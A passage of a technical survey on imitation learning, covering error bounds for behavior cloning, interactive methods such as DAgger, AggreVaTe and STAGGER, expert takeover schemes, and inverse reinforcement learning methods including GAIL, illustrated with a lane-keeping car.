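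The result also depends on using the same policy at every step. If each step has its own policy, the number of candidate policies multiplies with each step, so its logarithm grows in proportion to T. In the table, L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, L₁ is the same quantity for a single step, and the rates omit constants and slowly growing factors.

| Expert | Learner's policy | Gap if total reward is at most 1 | Gap if each step can earn 1 |
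|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared across steps | L/N | TL/N |
| Deterministic | Separate for each step | TL₁/N | T²L₁/N |
| Stochastic, worst case | Shared across steps | √(L/N) | T√(L/N) |
| Stochastic, recoverable | Shared across steps | Not applicable | μ√(TL/N) + TL/N |

A stochastic expert chooses some actions at random. If the options are equally good, as when a driver can pass a parked van on either side, the deterministic rate still applies. The learner needs far more data if the random choices affect the reward. With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and T = 100, the worst-case rate gives a gap of about 12, compared with 1.4 for a deterministic expert. At the worst-case rate, each doubling of T requires four times as many recordings to keep the gap constant. Recoverability reduces the gap to about 2.6 when μ = 1. For this row, μ must also include how much an action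 could gain over the expert's usual choice.

Foster and colleagues also proved that live queries cannot improve on the shared-policy rates in general, even with μ = 1. For example, suppose one drive in N takes place on an unusual road, where each wrong action adds loss only at its own step. A learner with N episodes has about a 37% chance of never seeing that road, and so never being able to ask the expert about it. It may then err on all T steps when it encounters the road later. Its expected loss is of order T/N with or without queries. This comparison counts a whole episode of expert labels as one unit, and the result can change if the expert charges by the label.

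### Longer episodes in practice

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned trained neural networks on tasks with adjustable horizons. The clones had the same architecture as their experts, which made the experts realizable. They also rescaled the rewards so the expert's total stayed about the same at every horizon. If the rescaled loss stays flat as the horizon grows, the loss in the original units therefore grows linearly.

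On Walker2d, the rescaled gap barely changed as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. On BeamRider, an Atari game, it shrank slightly as episodes lengthened from 50 to 300 steps, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

In a text task where the model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, by contrast, the gap grew with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy, and the size of the expert network's weights grew accordingly. An engineer who retrains on longer episodes and sees a growing gap could be seeing either compounding errors or a harder task. This is the reason to run one fixed clone for longer before retraining anything.

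### Why other proofs find quadratic growth

In the tasks where Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) found quadratic growth despite live queries, the loss is of order ST²/N, where S is the number of states. The expert's action leads to a new randomly drawn state, and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. Nearly all the states are rare, each appearing at a given step in about one episode in N. The right action in a state can also change from step to step, so an example from step 3 doesn't help at step 4. At every step, the learner may therefore reach a state it has no examples for, and its chance of guessing wrong is of order S/N. Because the learner can't leave a dead end, the total loss grows with T².

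Queries do not help because a learner that deviates from the expert's action enters the dead end, where it can learn nothing more. The best it can do is follow the expert, which gives it the same data as a recording.

A policy shared across time steps avoids these gaps in the data. If the correct action in a given state is the same at every step, a clone can learn it from examples at any step, and N recordings contain each rare state about T times in total. This resolves the apparent conflict with Foster and colleagues' linear rate.

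In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues kept the assumption of separate actions for each step but added that the expert can recover from mistakes. Under these assumptions, queries reduce the loss to order μST/N, while no method that uses only recordings can beat order ST²/N in the worst case. With S = 100 states, T = 100, N = 100,000 and μ = 1, the loss is about 0.1 with queries and 10 without, ignoring constants. The same paper includes a linear rate for cloning a simple linear expert with shared parameters, and Foster and colleagues extended this result to general policy classes.

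| Assumptions | Recordings only | With live queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate action for each step, permanent mistakes | ST²/N | ST²/N |
| Separate action for each step, recoverable mistakes | ST²/N | μST/N |
| One shared policy, realizable deterministic expert | TL/N | At least order T/N in the worst case |

Knowing how the environment works also helps. MIMIC-MD, a method by Rajaraman and colleagues, copies the expert in states that appear in the recordings and is designed to visit other states as often as the expert did. If the expert is deterministic and every transition probability is known exactly, the method's loss is at most of order ST^1.5/N, which is about 1 in the same example.

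Almost every practical system uses one network for all steps, so the last row of the table applies as long as the expert is realizable. Foster and colleagues note that cloning can still lose on the order of εT² if even the best available policy errs at a rate of ε per step. They also give a two-step task in which the expert's opening move is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct on the next move. DAgger learns the correction in a few episodes, while cloning has to learn the opening move. So a live expert can help even when the horizon is short.

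### Steering angles and exponential growth

Like the classical bound, these proofs count each action as right or wrong, so they are of little use for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that measuring the distance between actions instead does not solve the problem.

The core of the proof is a pair of tasks that produce identical recordings, in which the expert never shows how to correct a small sideways deviation. Suppose the learner responds to a deviation x with the correction a·x. With one choice of constants, the next deviation is (1.4 + a)x in the first task and (a − 0.9)x in the second. The expert would cancel the deviation in one step, using a = −1.4 in the first task and a = 0.9 in the second, but the learner cannot tell from the recordings which task it faces.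 The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the deviation 15% larger at every step in both tasks, so a deviation of one millimeter exceeds a meter within 50 steps.

Each environment damps out disturbances if the learner takes no action, but copying the expert's recorded actions removes the damping. The learner could tell the two tasks apart by asking the expert once about a sideways deviation or by practicing a little.

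In the full theorem, the learner's loss can reach on the order of 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for T = 100 and 17,000 for T = 200. The theorem covers any method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice, provided the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds the same kind of randomness in every state. If the environment amplifies disturbances on its own, the factor can be 2^T, and no choice of policy avoids it.

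Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a task built this way. During training, the clone's validation loss fell while its deviations in actual runs grew, and random actions eventually did better than any learned policy. But when Foster and colleagues trained with log loss on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, validation loss tracked reward closely. The exponential worst case is evidently not typical, but ruling it out requires running the policy, because validation loss alone isn't enough.

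### Two cheaper fixes

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) follows up with two remedies that need neither repeated queries nor a learned reward. In the simpler one, action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before it looks at the state again. If the environment damps disturbances, deviations shrink while each chunk runs, and the policy has fewer chances to amplify them. With long enough chunks, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the length of the run. The chunks can be fairly short, but predicting eight actions and using only the first does not help.

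Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a low-level controller keeps the arm close to the commanded position. For environments that amplify disturbances, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert responds after being knocked slightly off course. The other demonstrations have to stay free of added noise because it also shifts the average path, and a learner trained only on noisy runs can have an error that more data does not remove.

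On HalfCheetah, this method worked about as well as methods that query the expert in rounds. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies performed too poorly to reach useful states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated queries are unnecessary for near-optimal imitation, but their proof assumes smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from small disturbances. The method also requires new demonstrations, so a team can't use it if it has only old recordings, or if its expert can't safely drive a car that makes small, sudden movements.

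## Collecting corrections from a live expert

If a clone fails in states that are missing from the recordings, the most direct remedy is to let it reach those states and ask the expert what to do there. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this in rounds. The loop is easy to program, but it is harder to decide who controls the car while the learner still drives badly and which states are worth asking the expert about.

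### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues begin with ordinary cloning and then repeat the later steps. For the lane-keeping car, the procedure is:

1. The expert drives, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. A mixture of expert and learner drives. At each step, the car carries out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise.
3. The expert gives the right steering angle for every state the car reached, whoever was steering at the time.
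4. The engineer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The engineer lowers β and returns to step 2. After the last round, the engineer tests every policy and keeps the best one.

The expert's labels are added to the training data but do not control the car during that drive. If the learner drifts toward the edge of the lane, the expert's label may be "steer left," but the car may keep drifting. If it does, the expert also labels the states further off course, so the data includes the learner's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

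Mixing the expert's steering with the policy's is optional. Early policies make mistakes that later ones won't, and some steering from the expert keeps the car out of states that later policies won't reach. But the expert's share has to shrink toward zero, because the finished policy will drive alone.

Ross and colleagues compared several schedules for β in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. Mario got 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 units long when they halved β each round, and 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round. They suggest, plausibly, that this small difference arose because early learners often got stuck against obstacles, so much of the data showed Mario standing in the same place. An engineer can spot this waste by looking for near-duplicates in a round's data. Too much help from the expert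 can also slow learning. When β fell by only a tenth each round, the expert still chose about 14% of the actions in the 20th and last round, and the learner was still improving when the experiment ended.

In the same game, the clone got permanently stuck at obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so no demonstration showed what to do right next to it, and adding more demonstrations did not help.

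A person supplied the labels in a second experiment, on the racing game Super Tux Kart. The learner was a linear controller that steered from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. The clone kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on. With DAgger, the falls almost stopped after 5 rounds and stopped completely after 15.

DAgger helps less when an action barely affects the next input. In a third test, the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as one of many inputs. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

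### Why the rounds lead anywhere

Each new policy reaches new states, so a policy that fits all the old labels may fail on the next batch. It isn't obvious that this process ever settles. Ross and colleagues answered whether it does using online learning theory, which studies learners whose loss function changes every round.

In round i, the learner chooses a policy π_i before seeing that round's loss. Its regret is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even when an adversary picks the losses.

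For DAgger, let the loss in round i be a policy's error on the states that π_i reached. If the learner steers alone after the first round, the definition of regret gives:

average over rounds of (error of π_i on the states π_i reached) = ε + regret

Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds together. The left side averages each policy's error on its own states. At least one policy in the sequence must do no worse than the average, so the μεT bound applies to it:

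imitation gap ≤ μT(ε + regret)

Suppose a single policy could fit the pooled labels with 1% error, and the regret has fallen to 0.5%. With μ = 5 and T = 100, the best policy in the sequence loses at most 7.5 steps.

The regret shrinks because the engineer retrains on the data from every round so far. Choosing the policy that does best on all of that data is a standard online strategy called Follow the Leader. With strongly convex losses, its regret falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. A learner that trained only on the latest round might never settle on one policy. It could learn to recover from the left edge and forget how to recover from the right, then do the reverse in the next round.

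The proof does not strictly cover the way most engineers would use DAgger now, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Its required number of rounds is also very pessimistic, on the order of μ²T² with a few drives per round. A kart lap has about 1,000 steps, which would mean a million laps even with μ = 1, but the learner needed 15. The best policy may not be the last one, so the method includes the final test in step 5.

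### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this can go wrong on a road beside a cliff. A learner that immediately drives over the edge can agree with the expert on nearly every later step, because the expert only holds the wheel straight after that.

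AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) records the cost of each action tried. On each drive, the learner steers until a randomly chosen step and then tries some action. The expert takes over and drives to the end, and the engineer adds up the cost from that step on. This total is the expert's cost-to-go, a sample of the action value Q_E with the sign reversed. In a simple version, the engineer trains a model to predict the cost-to-go of each action, and the policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. As in DAgger, each round adds to the earlier data.

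The guarantee has the same form as before, except that μ disappears:

imitation gap ≤ T(ε + regret)

In this bound, ε is the average extra cost of the best available policy, not its rate of wrong actions. A mistake at the cliff edge can still incur a cost of up to T, but training now favors making unavoidable mistakes where they add little cost.

AggreVaTe needs costs that someone can observe or estimate, and many imitation projects don't have them. It also gets only one example from each drive, while DAgger gets T labels. In the version that tries actions at random and predicts costs by regression, the bound on the loss depends on the square root of the prediction error, so reducing the loss tenfold can require reducing that error a hundredfold.

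AggreVaTe can also fail when the learner is much less capable than the expert. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two routes to the same place, a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe road. The expert drives the short road easily, so its cost-to-go is lower there. AggreVaTe therefore trains the learner to take the short road, even if every policy the learner can represent would drive off a cliff. SEARN, an older method, avoids this by measuring the cost when the learner itself finishes the drive, which is dangerous in a real car if the learner drives badly.

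### Letting the expert take the wheel

DAgger has the same problem in a milder form, because it leaves an untrained policy in control while the expert only labels the correct actions. According to *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), a real attempt uses time, equipment, energy and often a person to supervise and reset the robot. A failure can also damage something or leave the robot somewhere it cannot continue from. People may also label less accurately when the car doesn't respond to what they do.

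Many teams therefore let the expert take control when a drive is going wrong. In human-gated schemes, a person watches and decides when to step in, which requires constant attention. In agent-gated schemes, the learner hands over control when its situation looks new or risky, so the result depends on how well it judges novelty and risk. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, point out that both kinds of rules had been based on intuition, without any guarantee.

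They derived a rule of their own, called AdapMen. The expert takes over whenever the learner's next action would cost more than a threshold p, assuming the expert drove afterwards. The training data consists of the states where this happened. If δ is the share of steps that trigger a takeover and ε is the learner's remaining error on the stored states, then:

imitation gap ≤ pT + δεT²

The first term accounts for the small mistakes that the expert leaves uncorrected. The second is the classical cloning bound multiplied by δ. With p = 0, the expert drives all the time, δ is 1, and the method becomes cloning. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is then 100, the number of steps in the whole drive. If only 2% of steps exceed a threshold of 0.05, the bound falls to 5 + 2 = 7.

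This bound does not require a small μ, so it can also be useful where some mistakes are permanent. However, it does require serious mistakes to be rare. If the learner would turn toward the cliff on half its steps, δ stays large and the quadratic term remains. The practical version also needs the expert's action at every step to calculate its criterion. A scripted expert can provide these actions automatically, but a person would still have to label the whole drive.

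Takeovers also make a learner look better than it is. A car may stay on the road only because someone keeps grabbing the wheel, so the engineer needs a separate score for the policy acting alone.

### One label per drive

DAgger requires a label at every step, although neighboring frames of a drive are nearly identical. Its comparison with cloning therefore depends on how labels are counted. Foster and colleagues counted a whole labeled trajectory as one unit and found that live queries cannot beat cloning in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labels and found that live queries can beat it.

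STAGGER (State-wise DAgger) runs the current policy for one episode, picks a single state from that episode at random, and asks the expert about only that state. The learner updates immediately, so the next state comes from a slightly better policy. If the expert labeled all T states in the episode first, the later labels would be for a policy that the first few might already have changed. In the worst case, this delay multiplies the number of labels needed by T.

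As before, let L be the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and let R be the most reward an episode can give. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bounds are:

- Cloning from N recorded trajectories: gap ≤ RL/N
- STAGGER with n live labels: gap ≤ μTL/n

To compare them at equal cost, suppose a live label costs C times as much as a recorded one. The price of n live labels would then buy Cn recorded labels, or Cn/T whole trajectories. Putting that number in place of N gives cloning a bound of RTL/(Cn). STAGGER's bound is smaller when μTL/n < RTL/(Cn), which simplifies to:

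C < R/μ

The lane-keeping car can earn 1 per step, so R = 100 for a drive of 100 steps. If the expert can undo any mistake while losing at most 5 steps' worth of reward, live labels are the better choice as long as they cost less than 20 times as much as recorded ones. With a million candidate policies, for example, an imitation gap of 1 takes about 6,900 live labels or 138,000 recorded ones. On CLIFF, where μ is as large as R, live labels are the better choice only if they are cheaper than recorded ones, which is unlikely.

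The rule is a rough guide, since it compares two upper bounds and a team rarely knows μ in advance. It also ignores practice time. The 6,900 labels in the example need 6,900 drives of ten seconds each, or about 19 hours of driving, while DAgger could collect as many labels from 69 drives. STAGGER therefore suits a project with a fast simulator and an expert whose time is scarce. Li and Zhang note that an expert who takes over for a few seconds may provide a run of corrections with less effort than by labeling each state separately.

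STAGGER was tested on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with 1,000-step episodes and trained networks as experts. Over ten runs, it generally matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper, which were easier to learn. On Walker2D, live labels still seemed worthwhile at three times the price of recorded ones. These ratios are modest, but Spencer and colleagues had already shown that a well-tuned clone does well on benchmarks of this kind, so little compounding error was left to correct. The robots' actions are also continuous, which the theory does not cover.

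### Starting from recordings

A learner that begins with no data can waste most of its early labels. Li and Zhang call this the cold-start problem and built a task to show how bad it can get. It has four groups of states:

| Where the learner is | After the expert's action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge | Usually stays on the edge, sometimes moves to a safe slope | Falls to the bottom |
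| Safe slope | Returns to the edge | Ends up in a rest area |
| Rest area | Gets out | Stays there |
| Bottom | No way out | No way out |

A clone's training data include many states from the edge and a few from the slope, but none from the rest area, because the expert never goes there. One mistake on the slope therefore leaves the clone stuck for the rest of the episode. STAGGER could learn how to leave the rest area from a single label, but its early policies fall off the edge long before they reach it. In the data, this appears as repeated rounds that end in the same failure and add hardly any new states.

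WARM-STAGGER combines recorded trajectories with live expert labels. It first rules out every candidate policy that disagrees with a recorded action, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Li and Zhang prove that with S states, roughly S/T recorded trajectories and a few live labels are enough to match the expert on this task. Cloning alone can still lose a constant fraction of the episode with on the order of S trajectories, and so can STAGGER alone with on the order of TS labels.

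Another simulation had 200 edge states and episodes of 100 steps. With 200 recorded state-action pairs, the learner still had to discover much of the edge by falling off it. With 800, it learned much faster than either method alone, and with 3,200, the live labels improved it right away.

The task is designed to favor the combination, and the results on the four simulated robots were less dramatic. Li and Zhang gave every method the same budget and spent between an eighth and half of WARM-STAGGER's budget on recordings. When both kinds of label cost the same, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER, and somewhat better on Ant. When live labels cost twice as much, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable mix of recordings and live labels did best on all four robots. Most projects already have some recordings, so a warm start takes little extra work.

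### When the labels conflict

More labels do not help if the expert acts differently in the same situation. The forest simulation by Swamy and colleagues, in which DAgger flew a drone into the first tree, is an example. Suppose that in front of a tree the expert turns 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. DAgger with a squared-error loss picks the angle with the smallest average squared error. Turning 20 degrees right matches half the labels but is 40 degrees off for the rest, which gives an average of 800. Flying straight ahead is 20 degrees off every time, which gives an average of 400. DAgger therefore learns to fly straight ahead, which the expert never does, and more labels with the same split do not change this.

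In DAeQuIL, the variant that got through the forest, each round starts as in DAgger. The discriminator then finds a function on which the learner's actions differ most from the expert's. The next policy is trained to keep this difference small for the functions from all rounds so far, with each function applied to the states from its own round. The training also includes a lightly weighted cloning loss.

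Swamy and colleagues based these functions on two quantities, a warning that a tree is straight ahead and the size of the change in heading. The size is 20 degrees whether the drone turns left or right, so the labels no longer conflict. When the warning is on, the expert makes a large turn and the learner doesn't, so the discriminator can penalize the difference. Over ten trials, the DAeQuIL drone flew clearly farther into the forest than the DAgger one. On a simulated rocket landing that cloning alone almost solved, the two methods did equally well.

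Even without knowing in advance which differences are irrelevant, an engineer can check for the problem by comparing the expert's labels in very similar states. If the labels form two clusters and the policy's action falls between them, the learner is averaging. A policy that outputs probabilities could represent both options, but it might still switch back and forth between them if it chose again at every step.

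### Corrections on a real robot

A person can't answer a question about every action of a robot that acts many times a second. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the questions are instead about where to apply skills the robot already has, such as picking up and placing. When the robot is unsure, it marks its plan on a camera image and waits. The person can confirm the plan, or reject it and show the right one. They can also relabel a rejected plan with a command it would have fulfilled. For example, if the robot was told to pick up the red bolt but planned to take the green one, the plan becomes a correct example for "green bolt".

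ASkDAgger adjusts how uncertain the robot must be before it asks for help. An engineer can set it to catch, for instance, 90% of the plans that would fail, so the robot carries out the other 10% unchecked. Hitting that target is hard because the robot gets no feedback on the plans it doesn't ask about. ASkDAgger therefore asks some questions at random and estimates the missing answers. In a test on handwritten digits with a target of 90%, it caught 89.9% of the errors, compared with 62.8% without the estimates.

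Luijkx and colleagues first compared ASkDAgger with three other versions of DAgger that ask selectively, on four simulated tasks with ten learners per method and 300 demonstrations each. A program acted as the teacher. ASkDAgger did as well or better on every task and needed far fewer demonstrations from scratch. It did best on objects that the training commands had never mentioned, because relabeled mistakes had supplied examples of them. However, if every kind of answer takes the teacher equal effort, ASkDAgger required more effort than the other methods to train on familiar objects.

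In the physical test, a robot arm put bolts of four colors into seven positions on a 3D-printed engine while a person answered its questions. Over 150 demonstrations, the robot's own success rate rose, and in the later stages most of the person's answers confirmed its plans. The questions also kept the combined success rate of robot and person high while the robot was learning. But the test did not compare the robot with a clone trained on 150 recorded demonstrations. Each command also required only one pick and one placement, so errors had little chance to compound.

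Luijkx and colleagues timed the answers from a 45-minute video of one session:

| Type of answer | Person's time | Total time, including the robot's |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the plan | 3.7 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Show the right plan | 7.0 seconds | about 40 seconds |
| Relabel a rejected plan | 7.5 seconds | about 8 seconds |

Confirming a plan takes the person about half as long as showing a new one, but it shortens the whole cycle by less than a tenth, because the arm needs 25 seconds to carry out either plan. Relabeling takes the person longest, but it produces another example in the least total time because the robot doesn't have to move.

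## Learning from recorded demonstrations with an adversary or an inferred reward

Collecting corrections requires a person or program that knows the right action in any state the learner reaches. Developers without one can use recorded demonstrations to infer a reward, then let the learner find by trial and error how to increase it.

### The shared loop

For the lane-keeping car, the procedure is:

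1. The current policy drives in a simulator or on a closed track.
2. A second model compares these drives with the expert's and proposes a reward. The reward is high for whatever the expert does more often than the learner, and low for whatever the learner does more often.
3. The policy practices until it earns more of this reward.
4. The engineer returns to step 1, and stops when no reward the second model can propose separates the learner from the expert.

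Suppose the learner drifts to the right edge of the lane and stays there. The expert rarely drives there, so the next learned reward is low at the edge. In DAgger, the expert would label those states "steer left." With a learned reward, the learner tries steering both ways and finds that steering left leads back to states with higher reward. Nobody has to know the correction in advance, but the learner has to practice enough to discover it.

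The methods differ mainly in which rewards the second model can propose and how much the policy practices before the reward changes.

### Matching features

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features the engineer has chosen. Write F(π) for the list of each feature's expected total over an episode under policy π, and w for the list of weights. The imitation gap is then:

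J(π_E) − J(π) = w · [F(π_E) − F(π)]

The learner doesn't know w. But if w has length at most 1, the gap is largest when w points in the same direction as the difference between the two lists, and its size is then the length of that difference:

largest possible gap = ‖F(π_E) − F(π)‖

For example, suppose one feature is the number of steps the car spends near the center of its lane and another is the number it spends braking. Over 100 steps, the expert's totals are 90 and 10, and the learner's are 60 and 50. The differences are 30 and −40, so the largest possible gap is √(30² + 40²) = 50. The reward that produces this gap adds 0.6 for each step near the center and subtracts 0.8 for each step of braking. The learner practices on this reward, its totals change, and the next reward depends on the remaining differences.

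Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published a variant in 2007 for engineers who already know which features are bad. The weights must be positive and add up to 1, so the largest gap comes from the single worst feature, which here is braking, with 40 extra steps.

Both guarantees cover only rewards that the features can express. If passengers dislike jerky steering and no feature measures it, a learner can match the expert's total for every feature and still steer jerkily.

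### The most random policy that matches

Matching totals doesn't determine the policy. A driver who brakes for ten steps before a bend has the same braking total as one who brakes for ten steps at random. Matching totals doesn't determine the reward either, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with both problems in 2008 with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Among the policies that match the expert's totals, their method picks the one with the highest entropy, which means the most random one. In the later version that *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* builds on, the reward r is the one that minimizes:

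(the largest value of J_r(π) + entropy(π) that any policy π can reach) − J_r(π_E)

Here J_r is the expected total reward under r. A reward of zero no longer explains a purposeful driver's behavior, because the best policy under that reward would act completely at random.

Minimizing this expression also matches the learner's feature totals to the expert's. When one weight rises slightly, the first term grows in proportion to the learner's total for that feature, and the second in proportion to the expert's. The expression stops changing only when the two totals are equal. Training therefore raises a weight while the expert's total for that feature is higher than the learner's, and lowers it while the expert's total is lower.

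When each action has only one possible outcome, the resulting policy picks each route with probability proportional to e raised to the route's total reward. Suppose 80% of recorded drivers take the highway to work and 20% take the back road. If the highway's total reward is higher by d, then e^d/(e^d + 1) = 0.8, so d is about 1.39. A method that assumed every driver takes the best route would have to treat a fifth of the trips as mistakes or rate the two routes as equal.

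Most of the computation goes into finding a new best policy after each change to the reward weights. A route planner can do this quickly on a road map, but for a car whose dynamics nobody has modeled, it takes a full round of reinforcement learning.

### From features to a discriminator

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, who invented GAIL, considered the case where the reward can be any function of state and action. If ρ_π(s, a) is how often policy π reaches state s and takes action a there, and ρ_E(s, a) is the same frequency for the expert, then the gap under a reward r is the sum over all pairs of [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)] · r(s, a). If the frequencies differ for any pair, the second model can choose a reward that makes the gap arbitrarily large, so the learner has to match every frequency exactly. This is useless with a limited set of recordings, because in a large environment nearly every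 state has a recorded frequency of zero, and the learner would have to avoid all of those states.

Ho and Ermon therefore added a penalty on the reward. They proved that inferring a penalized reward and then training a policy on it gives the same policy as directly minimizing some measure of the difference between ρ_π and ρ_E. Each penalty corresponds to its own measure, so the learner can skip the finished reward and minimize the measure. The penalty they chose leads to the GAIL objective, which the policy π minimizes and the discriminator D maximizes:

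average of log D(s, a) over the learner's steps + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the expert's steps − λ · entropy(π)

D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner, and λ sets how much the objective favors randomness. If a pair makes up a share p of the learner's steps and q of the expert's, the best estimate is D = p/(p + q). The policy's reward for that pair is −log D.

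Suppose steering straight near the edge makes up 5% of the learner's steps and 1% of the expert's. Then D is 5/6 and the reward is 0.18. If the percentages were reversed, D would be 1/6 and the reward 1.79, so the learner gains by choosing actions that the expert takes more often than it does. When all the frequencies match, D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69 everywhere. With the best discriminator and λ = 0, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of frequencies are identical. So GAIL can in principle copy any expert exactly, whereas a method with a few hand-picked features often can't.

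GAIL also shortens each round of training by taking only one gradient step on the discriminator and one step of trust region policy optimization (TRPO) on the policy. TRPO is a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

| | Feature matching | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Weighted sums of chosen features | The same, or a richer family | Any function the discriminator network can represent |
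| What the learner matches | Total of each feature | The same totals, as randomly as possible | Frequency of each state and action |
| Work for each new reward | A full planning or learning problem | A full planning or learning problem | One policy step |

### GAIL's first results

In 2016, Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and feature matching on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true reward. Each recorded trajectory contained only about 50 state-action pairs, so four of them came to about 200 examples. The table gives the scores on the five hardest tasks with the smallest set of recordings:

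| Task | Trajectories | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Feature matching did as well as the expert on Hopper, but on Ant it did much worse than random actions, which score about −70. Cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, where a simple arm moves its tip to a target. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, while the expert scored −4.

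These results established GAIL's reputation, but the clones' scores were suspiciously erratic. On Walker, the clone scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories and 1,264 with 18. Seven extra trajectories should not lower the score that much, and each score on these five tasks came from a single trained policy. Spencer and colleagues later retested such benchmarks and got much better clones, which suggests that poor training explains part of the original gap between GAIL and the clones.

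GAIL also required many environment steps for training, 25 million on most of the tasks in the table and 75 million on Humanoid. That is about as many as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. At ten steps a second, 25 million steps would take a real car 29 days of continuous driving. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training considerably.

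### A tree with 59,049 paths

Swamy and colleagues' εT bound for reward matching doesn't account for how much searching the learner must do. *Of Moments and Matching* illustrates this searching with a task called TREE, where every action leads to a new state and paths never rejoin. With 3 actions and 10 steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. A learner that matches rewards has to compare whole paths, because an early action determines which later states it can reach. A cloning method is given the expert's state at each step and only has to choose among 3 actions there, for a total of 30 options.

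*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) turned the example into a theorem. Every candidate reward in the proof is 1 at the end of one path and 0 everywhere else, so the learner gets no hint along the way. Reaching even half of the best possible score can then take a number of practice steps that grows like the number of actions to the power T. Most tasks are much easier than this, because real discriminators usually also reward the expert's intermediate states, which guides the learner. A maze is closer to the worst case, because a learner can wander for a long time before it reaches any state the expert visited.

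### Starting from the expert's states

This search does not use the recorded states the expert passed through. Swamy and colleagues start practice runs from those states. The simulator puts the learner into a recorded state from a random point in the episode, the learner tries an action, and the current policy continues to the end. In TREE, a learner that starts one step from the end of the expert's path has only three actions to compare. Once it has learned the last step, it can start two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning.

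With these resets, the practice needed in each round grows with T³ and the square of the number of actions. For 3 actions and 50 steps, T³ times 3² is about 1.1 million, while the tree has about 7 × 10²³ paths. (The full bound also divides by the square of the permitted error.)

However, the resets can bring compounding errors back. On CLIFF with T = 100, practice from the real start reveals that the earlier learner falls off one time in ten. If the simulator instead starts the learner at a random point on the expert's path, only one run in a hundred begins at the dangerous place. The average loss in practice is 0.001, which looks acceptable, but the finished policy still loses 10 points per episode. In the worst case, the gap grows as εT², just as it does for cloning.

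Practice from expert states still teaches the learner more than cloning does, because the learner sees where its own later actions lead. Swamy and colleagues describe a task with three rows in which the expert always stays in the middle row and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A clone copies the expert's first step, stays in the middle, and ends up at the bottom whenever it slips. A learner that plays out the rest of the episode learns to move up first, so that a slip only takes it back to the middle.

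Their practical method, FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets), starts each run in an expert state with probability α and at the normal starting point otherwise. The gap is at most the smaller of εT², with ε measured in runs from expert states, and ε'T, with ε' measured in runs from the normal start. Training on this mixture doesn't guarantee that either ε or ε' will be small, and Swamy and colleagues could not prove anything stronger.

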